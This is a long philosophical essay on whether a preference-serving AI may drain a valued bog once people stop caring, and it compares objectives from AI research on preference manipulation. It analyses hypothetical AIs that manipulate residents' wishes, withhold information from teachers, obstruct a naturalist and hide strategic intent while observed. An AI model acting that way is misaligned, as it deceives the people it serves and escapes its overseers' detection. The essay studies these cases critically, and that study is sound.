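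$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[U_{RT}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

For the town, let θ be the number of people who want the bog. A campaign violates the condition because it lowers θ below what it would otherwise have been. Waiting doesn't violate it, because for 34 years the AI does nothing to the bog or to anyone's opinion of it, and θ falls just as it would have anyway. In year 35 the AI drains the bog because draining scores higher by the preferences people have then. If 20% of newcomers would want the bog whether or not it still existed, draining it doesn't change anyone's preferences either, so the AI never violates the condition.

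Draining part of the bog early is different, because children who grow up beside the smaller bog may want it less than they would have wanted the whole one. If they do, the AI has changed how preferences develop, which the rule forbids even if the AI didn't intend this or say anything to anyone. So the definition covers draining the bog a fifth at a time, provided that each loss makes later generations want the bog less.

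By the same reasoning, the rule would forbid draining the bog in year 35 if later newcomers would have wanted the bog a little more had it still been there. That would protect the bog, but the AI would also have to avoid building a road or opening a library if doing so changed anyone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues consider the objective impractically cautious for this reason, and in most of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A designer might relax it to forbid only deliberate attempts to change people's minds. The AI could then drain the bog in year 35, and perhaps could also drain it a fifth at a time.

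It can also be hard to say what doing nothing would mean. Suppose a teacher asks the AI for places to take her class, and it leaves out the bog. It may have changed nothing compared with an AI that never answers questions, but it has kept thirty children from seeing the bog compared with one that gives complete answers. If it does this for every class for thirty years, it could produce the indifference it is waiting for. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the policy of doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where defining it is especially hard.

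### Waiting as a strategy

Two AIs could drain the bog in the same year for different reasons. One follows current wishes, keeping the bog while enough people want it and draining it when too few do, without having hoped for that change. The other wants the land, expects support for the bog to fade, and waits to drain it until doing so no longer goes against the balance of people's wishes.

Whether a preference-serving AI gains from the decline depends on how its designer set the zero point. If satisfied wishes add value, the AI loses from the decline, because the town's yearly total falls from 8,000 units to 5,000. It would do better if newcomers loved the bog. If only frustrated wishes count, the AI gains. It starts with 5,000 units of frustration a year, and as the number of people who mind falls towards 200, it can drain the bog and cut the total towards 2,000.

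Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. This distinction doesn't separate the two AIs, because both allow the town's concern to fade and both drain the bog. It does separate waiting from campaigning, since a campaigner causes the indifference and a waiting AI only lets it happen. But it can't excuse draining the bog, which the AI does in every version of the story. If destroying the bog is wrong even when few people mind, an AI that waits and then drains it still does wrong.

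The two AIs differ in what they would do if circumstances changed. Suppose a naturalist moves to town and starts leading children on walks to the bog. The AI that follows current wishes would help her if people wanted the walks. The strategist would have a reason to schedule another activity at the same time. So a designer has good grounds to worry about the strategist even if it has so far behaved just like the other AI, and watching the two during years when nothing like this happens may not be enough to tell them apart.

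An AI that merely follows people's wishes is harder to criticise than one that shapes them. Nobody manipulated Americans by leaving communist books on the shelves once most of the people who wanted a ban had died, and many would call that change progress. A government that acts on the wishes of the living is doing what democracies are supposed to do. One objection is that the AI is in charge of the bog, and a caretaker who lets something fall into neglect is more to blame than a passer-by. But to prevent the neglect, the AI would have to keep people interested in the bog, which would also shape their wishes. It would need a reason to favour one set of future wishes over another, and a preference-serving AI has such a reason only if one set would be easier or more rewarding to satisfy.

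### Reasons to delay

Even an AI with no concern for the bog itself might put off draining it, because draining may be permanent while people's wishes can change again. People can partly restore some drained peatland, but they can't bring back a species that lived nowhere else. In 1967, Krutilla was worried about irreversible changes to the American landscape. In a passage quoted by Banzhaf (2017), he suggested that technology might have made the fear of running out of raw materials obsolete, and that the central problem was now to provide unspoiled nature for the present and the future. *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (Resources, 2017) explains that his reasons for valuing nature included keeping open the option of enjoying it later.

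The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this idea more exact in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which showed that postponing an irreversible decision can have value when one may learn something in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. According to the OECD, which publishes guidance on weighing costs and benefits, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

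In year 35, 496 people want the bog. Suppose, unlike in the original example, that the AI can't predict what happens next, and that it compares two periods of equal length, now and later. There is one chance in four that interest revives and 900 people want the bog later. Otherwise the number falls to 300. The yearly figures for the two periods, added together, are:

| What the AI does | Now | Later, on average | Total |
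|---|---|---|---|
| Drains the bog now | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Commits itself to keeping the bog | 4,960 | 4,500 | 9,460 |
| Keeps the bog now, decides later | 4,960 | 6,000 | 10,960 |

The last row is highest because the AI can keep the bog if interest revives, which yields 9,000 units, and drain it if not, which yields 5,000. Waiting loses 40 units now and gains 1,000 on average later. An AI that compared only the first two rows would drain the bog and lose the chance of that later gain.

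The uncertainty here is about what people will want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) considers the same kind of uncertainty and finds that the resulting option values can be powerful motives for conservation. Under certain conditions, they have the same effect as a lower discount rate, so benefits far in the future count for more.

But this reason for delay weakens as support falls. When 496 people mind, a 1% chance of revival is enough to justify waiting. In year 60 about 378 people mind, so waiting loses some 1,215 units and the chance has to be at least 30%, rising to 55% by year 100. If the AI can predict that interest in the bog will never revive, it has nothing to learn by waiting, so the quasi-option value is zero from the start, even though the loss of the bog would be permanent.

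How the AI learns also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. An AI might instead drain a fifth of the bog to see how much people mind. The chance to learn this way would give it a reason to start draining, but the result could mislead it, because children who grew up with the smaller bog might not miss the drained part.

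The AI may have no reason to delay, depending on how it counts wishes. In the table, satisfied wishes add value, so an AI that drains the bog gives up the satisfaction of 900 people who might have come to love it. If only frustrated wishes count, and people in a town without a bog would never come to want one, the AI gives up nothing. The surest way to avoid disappointing those 900 people would then be to drain the bog before they learned to love it, because they would never form a wish that could be frustrated.

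## If no one minds, has anything been lost?

Suppose an AI has drained the bog and no one minds, either because the last person who loved it has died or because the AI persuaded that person to love something else. The farms do well, and it isn't obvious that anything bad has happened.

### A world that no one sees

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that he did. He asked readers to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever could. One contains everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought that it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty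 to bring it about if we could do nothing more valuable.

If readers agree that beauty makes the unseen world even slightly better, Sidgwick's principle fails. The beauty's value can't come from anyone's enjoyment, so it must also count in inhabited worlds, in addition to the value of people's enjoyment.

But Moore thought this value was very small. In any real choice, he wrote, some effect on conscious beings ought to come first. Lamb (2018) points out in *The Last Man* that later in the same book Moore called the value of beauty by itself negligible compared with the value of someone's being conscious of it. Moore eventually gave up the view. In 1912 he wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains some feeling, and in 1942 that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. His change of mind doesn't refute the example, but it suggests that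 the intuition behind it is not very firm.

Seventy years after Moore's book, the philosopher Richard Routley made a similar argument about living things. His paper *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), which Attfield (2008) reprints in *The Ethics of the Environment*, introduced the last man, who has survived the collapse of the world and sets about destroying every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. Routley was arguing against a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man obeys this principle, but Routley thought the man still acts wrongly and concluded that the principle must be false.

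The animals complicate the example, because even a painless death may deprive an animal of a good life. A better test for an impersonal good is to imagine the last man poisoning a bog full of moss. The philosopher Donald Scherer used a cleaner example, comparing a lifeless planet with a planet called Flora, where the only organisms are like plants. Attfield thinks most people would see nothing wrong in itself with destroying the lifeless planet but would judge destroying Flora differently. He cites no survey, and he accepts that some people disagree.

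Routley's second example, the last people, is closer to the case of the town. Radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely kill all the wild animals, farm all the arable land, and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may have good reasons, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping everyone too busy to worry about extinction, but Routley thought they would still be behaving badly. As Lamb observes, this example sets the value of nature against real benefits to people, as the choice between the bog and the farmland does.

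If Moore's early view is right, draining the bog loses something, and the loss is the same whether the AI shaped people's wishes or waited for those wishes to fade. But someone could agree with Moore about the two worlds and still drain the bog, because the loss may be too small to justify keeping it. In year 35 of the waiting example, an independent value of 40 units a year would have been enough to justify keeping the bog. If nobody minded, that value would have to be 5,000.

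One objection is that people can't really imagine a world without an observer, because they are observing the beautiful world as they picture it. Altshuler's *The Value of Nonhuman Nature* makes a similar point about the last man. Even if a story stipulates that there will be no future generations, readers may still have them in mind when they react to it. Altshuler adds that many of his students see nothing wrong in most of these cases. Even people who have the intuition may be mistaken, just as someone may feel it is wrong to take an old car apart and then decide the feeling is ridiculous. Don Mannison, an early critic whom Lamb quotes, asked what a believer could say to someone who did not share the intuition. A survey would show how many people share it but not whether they are right.

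These doubts weaken the evidence for impersonal value, but they do not show that no such value exists. In *Saving the Last Person from Radical Scepticism*, Pho and Thompson (2023) make this reply to the philosopher Toby Svoboda, who argues that we can never have evidence that nature has intrinsic value, meaning value as an end and not only as a means. They think his argument at best leaves us uncertain whether nature has such value.

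Another objection is that we are really condemning the last man's character. Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, describes a rich man who bought a house with a beautiful garden, cut down everything in it, including a huge old avocado tree, and covered the ground with asphalt. Hill asks what sort of person would do that. He argues that an act can reveal a fault even if it harms nobody and violates no rights, as when a grandson pretends to be devoted to his grandmother until he inherits her money, then secretly spits on her grave. Hill thinks that, similarly, people who are indifferent to nature often lack humility, although he allows that some do not.

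Attfield reports the common reply that something must make cutting down the tree vandalism. If the tree had no value, it is hard to see why destroying it would show bad character. Hill could answer that the fault lies in thinking that only people and animals matter, but someone who denies impersonal value does think that, and may not see it as a fault.

The two explanations give different results when nobody is to blame. Suppose a landslide buries the last bog after the last person has died. On Hill's explanation, there is nothing to regret, but on Moore's early view the world has become worse if the bog was beautiful. If an AI drains the bog instead, the AI itself may have no character to criticise, but we can still ask Hill's question about the people who built it and put it in charge.

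### Astroturf and electronic birds

Perhaps the loss falls on people, even though they do not notice it. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, Barry (1999) quotes Moore's two worlds at length, but he also describes a world with people in it, who have learned to enjoy walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead. He writes that "something horrible" would have happened to human beings if they did not miss the real things.

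These people have what they want, so Barry concluded that preference satisfaction can't be the measure of what one generation owes the next. We disagree about what a good life is, and Barry thought it would be "presumptuous – and unfair" to make future people's choices for them by leaving them the means to live a good life as we conceive it. He suggested that we keep their options open instead, and admitted that this idea needed more work.

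Zwarthoed (2016) takes up that work in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* She imagines a future in which all plants and animals are extinct, machines do everything they now do to keep people alive, and people are as comfortable as well-off Westerners are today. No one can watch a golden-cheeked warbler any more, but the money that would have saved the warblers may have paid for a vaccine against colds, an option people would not otherwise have had.

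If we count options, these people may have as many as we do. Counting also gives the choice of whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower the same weight as the choice of a religion. As the economist Amartya Sen pointed out, it implies that someone choosing among three terrible options is as free as someone choosing among three excellent ones.

We could instead value a set of options by how much people want what is in it. But if the set is worth only as much as the option a person likes best, the other options add nothing. Someone who prefers the electronic bird gains nothing from the chance to hear a real one, so this approach again measures only preference satisfaction. A defender might say that leaving future people many options is a sensible precaution because we don't know what they will want. Zwarthoed answers that this assumes their preferences don't depend on what we leave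 behind. If people come to like whatever they find, a single option would satisfy them.

She therefore looks for a reason to value options that does not depend on preferences, and finds one in the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy. An autonomous person is, roughly, the author of her own life. Autonomy requires certain mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz gives two examples of people without an adequate range. A man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on has only trivial choices. A woman who shares a small island with a dangerous animal has to put all her effort into staying alive.

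An adequate range must also be varied enough that the options together let a person use all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use. These include the capacities to move around, exercise the body, stimulate the senses, and engage the imagination, the affections and the mind.

The plastic world might pass this test, since its inhabitants have gyms, computer games, difficult art and mathematics. Zwarthoed responds by making the test stricter. Raz thinks an autonomous person must be able to choose a life in which she develops all her capacities to the full, even if she decides against it. Zwarthoed infers that an adequate range of options must make full development possible. She then needs evidence from psychology that contact with living things develops people's capacities in ways nothing artificial could.

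She acknowledges how limited that evidence is. In one experiment, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing in a built environment. But designers might learn to reproduce this effect artificially. The effect might also depend on liking nature, a preference that could itself disappear.

Zwarthoed finds the research on learning more promising. A hiker knows that she can control where she walks but not the weather, whereas someone looking for a job can't easily tell how much depends on her own efforts. Nature also doesn't criticise anyone, which may help people build confidence, and its variety gives children a great deal to name and classify. But these studies compare people who have a lot of contact with nature to people who have little, and no one has studied people in a world without nature. Zwarthoed speculates that living things may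 stimulate people in a unique way because no human designed them.

Even if Zwarthoed is right, her argument supports keeping nature only as an option for people. She explicitly sets aside whether a world without plants and animals would be impersonally bad. Her standard is fairly demanding, since she doubts that a world with only pot plants would be enough. She also thinks seed banks would be a poor substitute, because people who had never seen a tree might be less willing to plant one. But the town could lose one remote bog and still have woods, rivers and birds. If the AI drained the bog after waiting, her argument would give little reason to object unless much else was disappearing too. It would give a reason to object to a manipulative campaign, because autonomy requires freedom from manipulation, but that objection would apply even if the bog survived.

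Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, also sets intrinsic value aside but gives a different explanation of what is wrong with Barry's world, which she calls the "Horrible World". In her view, earlier people acted unjustly by making some ways of life impossible. A man who wants to live as a samurai today will seem odd but can still have a sword and shield made, but a woman who wants to watch birds cannot do so in a world without them. Some ways of life depend on a particular place, such as the ancestral lands of the Zuni people at Bears Ears in the western United States.

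Clark shows how a reasonably just society could reach this point gradually. Its citizens have a 100-acre forest and vote to clear one acre for a basketball factory. The next year they clear another for a museum, and eventually only 50 acres are left. Every vote was fair, but cleared land rarely becomes forest again, and people can always vote to clear more. Those who have known only 50 acres take that as their baseline.

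She concludes that even a unanimous vote would not entitle the living to make a way of life permanently impossible, because future people might want it. This argument protects the bog better than Zwarthoed's. An AI that waited until nobody minded could still be acting unjustly, because people might come to want a life that depends on the bog, whether or not anyone ever does.

Clark acknowledges that it is hard to decide how narrowly to define a way of life. If "being outside" counts as one, almost nothing we do could make it impossible, but if skiing at one resort counts, we would have to preserve nearly everything. A botanist who spent her career studying the bog's mosses might have a way of life that depended on the bog. The woman who never goes near it but wants it to exist probably does not.

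### The welfarist's answer

A consistent welfarist says that if nobody suffers from a change or minds it, nothing has been lost. Sidgwick, whom Moore quotes at length, anticipated part of the case against this view. He knew that people can devote themselves to beauty or knowledge without thinking about who will benefit, but he believed they would agree, on reflection, that these are worth pursuing only if they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life. This could also explain the reaction to the last man. People who love forests do not ask who benefits every time they want to save one, so their concern continues even when a story has removed everyone who could benefit.

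The welfarist's answer looks sensible in the case of ancient Britain's rhinoceroses, because it is difficult to think of anyone whose life is worse without them. If their absence is a loss, it has made no difference to anybody for thousands of years. The economist Robert Solow, whom Zwarthoed quotes, thought that we owe the future "a general capacity to create well-being, not any particular thing". On that view, a town that gives up a bog nobody wants for good farmland has treated its descendants well.

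This answer depends on what well-being is. If it consists of satisfied preferences or pleasant experiences, the people in Barry's world may have lost nothing. But some welfarists might think contact with living nature improves a life whether or not the person wants it. They could agree with Barry that something bad had happened to these people, but they would still have no reason to keep a bog that nobody visited or cared about.

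Welfarists can also object to the way an AI changed people's minds. It may have lied to them, or secretly changed their wishes when they wanted to go on caring about wild places. But welfarists can't say that draining the bog afterwards made matters worse. Suppose an AI runs the same campaign in two towns, each with a bog, until nobody in either town wants to keep theirs. The AI then drains one bog for farmland, but a legal dispute stops it from draining the other. A welfarist would say that the AI wronged both towns equally, and that the town that still has its bog is now worse off because it didn't get the farmland. Many people would find this the wrong way round, because the threat to the bog was what made the campaign so objectionable.

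Welfarists also struggle to explain why manipulation is wrong if everyone ends up satisfied. They can add a separate rule against it, since welfarism as Bramble defines it concerns only which outcomes are better. But if the rule is justified because manipulation usually makes people worse off, it loses that justification when manipulation leaves them more satisfied, as in the example of the digital model.

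If the AI only waited, there was no manipulation to object to. A welfarist who equates well-being with satisfied preferences also has no complaint, unless the wishes of the dead still count.

### Caring now about a future in which no one cares

Someone can reject Moore's view and still disagree with the welfarist. Even if nothing would have value if nobody valued anything, it doesn't follow that people can value only themselves and their own experiences. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, draws on Routley's work to distinguish the source of value from the things that have it. Human beings might be the source of all value and still value a moss for its own sake. Hill (2006) similarly argues, without relying on a metaphysics of intrinsic value, that it can be good to value natural things for their own sakes.

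A person who values the bog in this way probably wants it to exist in 2100 even if nobody cares about it by then. Some wishes matter to us only while we have them. If a man wants soup for dinner and then loses his appetite, he has no reason to be sorry that nobody made it. The wish for the bog to survive is probably more like a father's concern for his daughter. If he learned that he would soon be given a drug that would make him stop loving her, it would not comfort him to hear that he wouldn't mind what happened to her afterwards.

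So even if no one will mind the loss, we may still have reason to object to it now. That future indifference would rule this out only if an event could matter to us solely because of the wishes people have when it happens or later. The father's reaction suggests that few of us believe this about the things we love most. But a preference-serving AI with the real-time objective does judge events this way, since it counts only current preferences.

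The philosopher Stanley Benn applied the idea to art in a 1974 address. He imagined that everyone was certain to die next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would have something more to regret if some outstanding works were going to be destroyed at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people would share this feeling. But even if few do, they can have a reason to object to the destruction, because they feel the regret now and it doesn't depend on anyone being alive afterwards.

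The philosopher Ernest Partridge tried to show that people in general have a reason to care about the future, because they need to care about something beyond themselves. Attfield points out that people can satisfy that need without any concern for nature. Devotion to a chess club, for example, might be enough.

We can understand Barry's remark about "something horrible" in the same way. He and his readers can be appalled by the plastic world because of what they value now, even if its inhabitants have missed no objective truth. But the inhabitants can judge us too, and might think we wasted money on real trees and let people catch colds that a vaccine could have prevented. If values come only from the people who hold them, their judgement has the same standing as ours.

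If our wishes about 2100 are to have authority over the people living then, we need a better reason than having held them first. The early settlers who hated the New England forest might have been dismayed to learn that later Americans would love it, but we don't think their dismay would have given later Americans a reason to cut down the trees.

The woman who loves the bog doesn't need such authority to object. Like the people who come after her, she can judge the future only by her own values. Because they won't be able to change what she leaves them, she has a reason to take their possible disagreement seriously, but she doesn't have to accept the drainage. Barry worried about making future people's choices for them. Draining the bog would do this more permanently than keeping it, because they could still drain it later but might be unable to restore it.

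The 800 people who want the bog to survive can therefore object today both to a campaign against it and to a plan to wait until they are dead, since it would survive neither. But they might give some later people's replies more weight than others. If newcomers grow up knowing about the bog and simply prefer farmland, the 800 have to take that preference as seriously as their own. If residents say they are happy with a digital model because an AI manipulated them into loving it, the 800 have good reason to give their satisfaction less weight. The same is true of newcomers who are indifferent because an AI kept their teachers from hearing about the bog.

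Only people who care about the bog have these reasons to object, so when the last of them dies, nobody in the town will have any. An AI that counts only the preferences of people alive in 2100 will then find no objection to draining the bog, even though 800 people once had one.

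## Would it help to count earlier or better-informed wishes?

A designer who wanted the 800 people's objection to outlast them could change which wishes the AI counts. The AI might go by what people wanted before it arrived, keep counting their wishes after they die, or consider what they would want if they knew more. None of these changes requires the AI to value the bog for its own sake.

Two plans described earlier can test each proposal. In the campaign, the AI gets the 800 to love a digital model of the bog and then drains the bog, which raises the town's yearly total from 8,000 units to 13,000. In the waiting plan, it does nothing while newcomers who care less replace the original residents, and it drains the bog in year 35, when 496 people still want the bog. Satisfied wishes add value in the sums that follow.

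### The last wishes or the first

People often see more clearly in hindsight, so a designer might judge everything by the wishes they have at the end. Alternatively, the designer might judge everything by the wishes they had at the start, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues call these the final-reward and initial-reward objectives:

$$U_{FR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

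The only difference from the real-time objective is the subscript on *R*. The person as she is at the end, or as she was at the start, now rates every step.

Final wishes constrain the AI even less than real-time ones, because they leave out everything people wanted along the way. If an AI with the real-time objective could act only once, it would leave Bob alone, since he hates his first conspiracy theory. An AI with the final-wishes objective would still show him one, because he is glad of it by the time he judges. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, since people rate a response after reading it, when any flattery has already worked.

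Suppose every year is scored by the wishes the town will have in year 100. The AI can then drain the bog and build the digital model straight away, and leave the campaign until year 99. All hundred years score 13,000 units, although the town spent nearly all of them wanting its bog back. In the waiting example, about 280 residents will want the bog in year 100, so it is worth 2,800 units in every year, including the first. The AI therefore drains it at once instead of waiting, even though 800 people object.

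Counting initial wishes works much better. The 800 people wanted the bog at the start, so it stays worth 8,000 units a year whatever they later think, and the digital model is worth nothing. Neither the campaign nor waiting changes these values.

But "initial" means the day someone switched the AI on. The objective fixes the baseline at that day, and in most places the baseline had shifted long before anyone could have built the AI. If that day falls in year 35 of the waiting example, 496 people want the bog and the AI drains it immediately. If the town has already lost two-thirds of its bog, a fifth at a time, the AI will protect the remaining third, which people have come to think of as the whole. An AI switched on among the early settlers of New England would have kept counting their hatred of the forest for as long as it ran.

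A designer might try to correct this by measuring people's wishes again every ten years. In the waiting example, the AI counts 527 people who want the bog in year 30 and 467 in year 40, so it drains the bog in year 40 instead of year 35. Repeated measurement doesn't reliably undo earlier influence either. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whom an AI has kept in a certain state of mind may ask to stay in it.

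They also show that counting initial wishes doesn't remove every reason to change people. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps him at it because his earlier self would have approved.

The town would have a similar problem with its other decisions. By year 100, newcomers make up 87% of the population, and the AI ignores what they want from their roads, schools and hospitals. Probably no one would accept this to protect a bog.

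### What it costs to hold on to old values

Tomašev and colleagues tried to calculate how much worse off people are when they are anchored to their past values. In their model, each person's assistant pulls her back towards its picture of what she used to value. At any time, one set of values suits the surroundings best, and people do better the closer their values are to it. That set drifts as technology and social conditions change, and people follow it by learning from experience.

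For steady drift, the distance by which a person trails behind the best set is

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w}\, v$$

Here *v* is the speed of the drift, *w* is how fast she learns from her surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's influence and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her. With the researchers' standard settings (*w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), a person whose assistant has no influence (α = 0) trails by 20 steps' worth of drift. The lag grows to 40 steps' worth when α is 0.1 and to 100 when α is 0.4.

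Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the combined error of a person and her assistant always grows as the influence grows, so any fixed level of influence adds some error. In their simulations, people under strong influence also recovered more slowly when conditions changed suddenly. After an extreme change, some of them stayed stuck and kept relying on their assistants, which still agreed with them. If institutions follow people's values, the whole society also adapts more slowly.

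Their assistant is less extreme than an AI that counts only a person's initial wishes, because it represents her values as a moving average of her past values, which eventually catches up. Fixing that representation on one date corresponds to setting λ to zero, and the lag then grows without limit.

One proposal is to weaken the assistant's influence whenever a person no longer fits her surroundings, and to update its picture of her faster at the same time. Without the faster updating, the assistant would start pulling her back toward its old picture of her once things calmed down.

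These results depend on the assumption that the surroundings move in the right direction. If life in the town comes to reward people who never think about the bog, a lasting love of the bog counts as maladjustment in the model, and the proposed remedy would weaken the attachment that keeps the bog safe. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change, and that an anchor to the past might protect people against, for example, the erosion of human rights. The model also keeps the same people throughout, so it doesn't cover one generation replacing another. It gives a good reason to expect that freezing values would be harmful in a changing world, but it can't show whether people ought to lose their concern for wild places.

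### The wishes people would have had anyway

A designer could let values change but stop the AI from profiting by its own influence. Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective does this by judging each moment according to the wishes people would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

$$U_{NS} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

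The inner sum covers every state of mind a person could be in and weights each state's rating by the probability that she would have been in it without the AI. The campaign now fails because the 800 would have gone on wanting the bog, so their new love of the digital model gets no weight. But waiting succeeds, because support would have fallen to 496 without the AI.

The objective also discards influence that we might welcome. Suppose the AI answers children's questions about mosses so well that 200 more people love the bog in year 35. The bog now has 696 supporters, but the AI counts only the 496 it would have had anyway, and drains it. The objective excludes only the AI's own influence, so if a developer spends ten years advertising the new farms, the AI treats the resulting loss of interest in the bog as natural. Two AIs from different companies could each treat the effects of the other's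 campaign this way, and each could then drain a bog because the other had reduced support for it.

Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective forbids influence outright, so it also stops the campaign. But it allows waiting, as an earlier section showed, and it rules out almost every action the AI could take.

Another way to stop an AI from investing in people's future wishes is to make it ignore the future. The campaign uses up 800 units and then gains 5,000 a year. An AI that looks only a month ahead would count a gain of about 417 units against the 800 used, so it wouldn't campaign. If it looked a full year ahead, it would.

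But a short horizon creates a new danger for the bog. Suppose draining it would also allow a single sale of peat worth 300 units. Over the next month, draining would yield about 717 units and keeping the bog would yield 667. The AI would therefore drain a bog that 800 people want, for an advantage that disappears within weeks. It would also have no reason to wait for interest to revive, and in year 35 it would drain the bog as soon as draining came out ahead.

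### No worse than doing nothing

The most cautious of the eight objectives doesn't choose between earlier and later wishes. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction by the standard of every set of preferences that could arise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

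Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one for which no other passing policy would satisfy some preferences better without satisfying others worse. The AI may still influence people if every version of them would be content with the result.

This protects the bog from both plans. The town's original preferences did arise, so they are among those that could arise, and by their standard draining the bog is a loss of 3,000 units a year. That remains true in year 35 and in year 100, when most of the people who had those preferences are dead.

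It would even protect a bog that nobody had ever cared about. If the AI could persuade the town to love the bog, then preferences that favour the bog could arise, and the AI has to respect them whether or not anyone comes to hold them. This seems to be the protection we were looking for, but a persuasive AI could also get people to love a heap of gravel by the road, so it would not be allowed to move the gravel. It would also not be allowed to restore a bog that the council had already drained, since it could have persuaded people to love the fields.

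So the rule protects whatever would be there if the AI did nothing, which may or may not include the bog. If the council is going to drain the bog anyway, draining it is no worse than inaction, and the AI may help. In many of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only policy that satisfies the rule. They suggest that in such cases it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

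### The wishes of the dead

Counting initial wishes protected the bog partly because the AI went on counting residents who had died. The AI could do this openly, counting the wishes of the dead along with those of the living. The original residents in the waiting plan never changed their minds, and they wanted the bog to exist whether or not they were around to see it. If a wish is satisfied whenever what was wished for is true, a dead person's wish can be satisfied or frustrated like anyone else's.

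Suppose people leave the town only by dying, and a dead person's wish for the bog counts for some fraction of a living person's. By year 35, about 444 residents who wanted the bog have died, and counting each of their wishes at 1% is enough to tip the total back towards keeping the bog. The number of dead supporters keeps growing as the living ones dwindle. If each dead supporter counts for a quarter of a living one, the AI never drains the bog.

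This assumes that wishes for the farmland stop counting when the people who held them die, while wishes for the bog do not. There is some reason for the difference, since most people who wanted the farmland wanted food and income for themselves, and those wishes lapse at death. But a farmer who wanted the valley to be farmed forever had a wish that was as independent of his own survival as any wish for the bog.

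Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubts that past desires have much force, even for the person who had them. From the age of seven until he was 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, though he thought no less of poetry. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. If he may ignore his own earlier wishes, newcomers to the town might reasonably ask why they should follow those of strangers.

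Parfit imagines an opponent who answers that someone who changes his mind has rejected his old desire, whereas a dead person's desires become past without any change of mind. Parfit replies that this answer is incomplete because it covers only desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting, and his own wish to be a poet just faded. But many people who want the bog to survive do think it is worth keeping, so the answer has some force in their case.

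Some readers have taken Parfit's view to imply that nothing after our deaths matters as far as our desires are concerned. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that this inference depends on an equivocation. Parfit can consistently hold that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about without becoming indifferent to what happens after death.

A utilitarian may still give the dead no weight of their own. On this view, people should carry out wills and keep promises to the dying because the living can plan more confidently if they expect the same treatment, or perhaps because we might be wrong to give the dead no weight. The first reason could help the bog. Newcomers who feel nothing for it may still want their own last wishes respected, and so want to keep up the custom. This protection is derivative and indirect, since it lasts only as long as enough living people value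 the custom more than the farmland.

If the wishes of the dead count, all of them count, including those of the Americans who wanted to ban communist books from libraries. Most of them died without changing their minds, and their wishes would now stand against those of people who want to read the books. Someone would also have to decide how much extra weight a wish gets for having lasted. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* discusses how hard it is to compare preferences held at different times and for different lengths of time, a problem for anyone who wants to maximise satisfaction across past, present and future. Giving more weight to lasting wishes might let a woman who wanted the bog for sixty years outweigh several newcomers who have wanted farmland since the spring, but it might also favour a man who wanted his neighbour's trees cut down for just as long.

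Counting the wishes of the dead helps less against the campaign. If the 800 die in love with the digital model, their last wish is for the model, and the AI would have to set that wish aside to count their earlier one for the bog. Parfit thinks that people can usually ignore desires they lost through a change of mind, but he makes an exception where the change was a corruption, as when an ageing poet makes worse and worse selections of his own work. A change that an AI brought about by deceit could well be another corruption. But to call it one, we need a standard for good and bad changes, and we can't get that standard from people's wishes, because the old and new wishes disagree.

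### Old attachments and new ones

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would erase a man's love for his wife, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and leave him with desires that are easier to satisfy, such as watching television and doing mindless work. He would be more satisfied over his whole life, yet he might reasonably refuse the pill. One explanation is that we have reason to satisfy the desires he already has, but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them.

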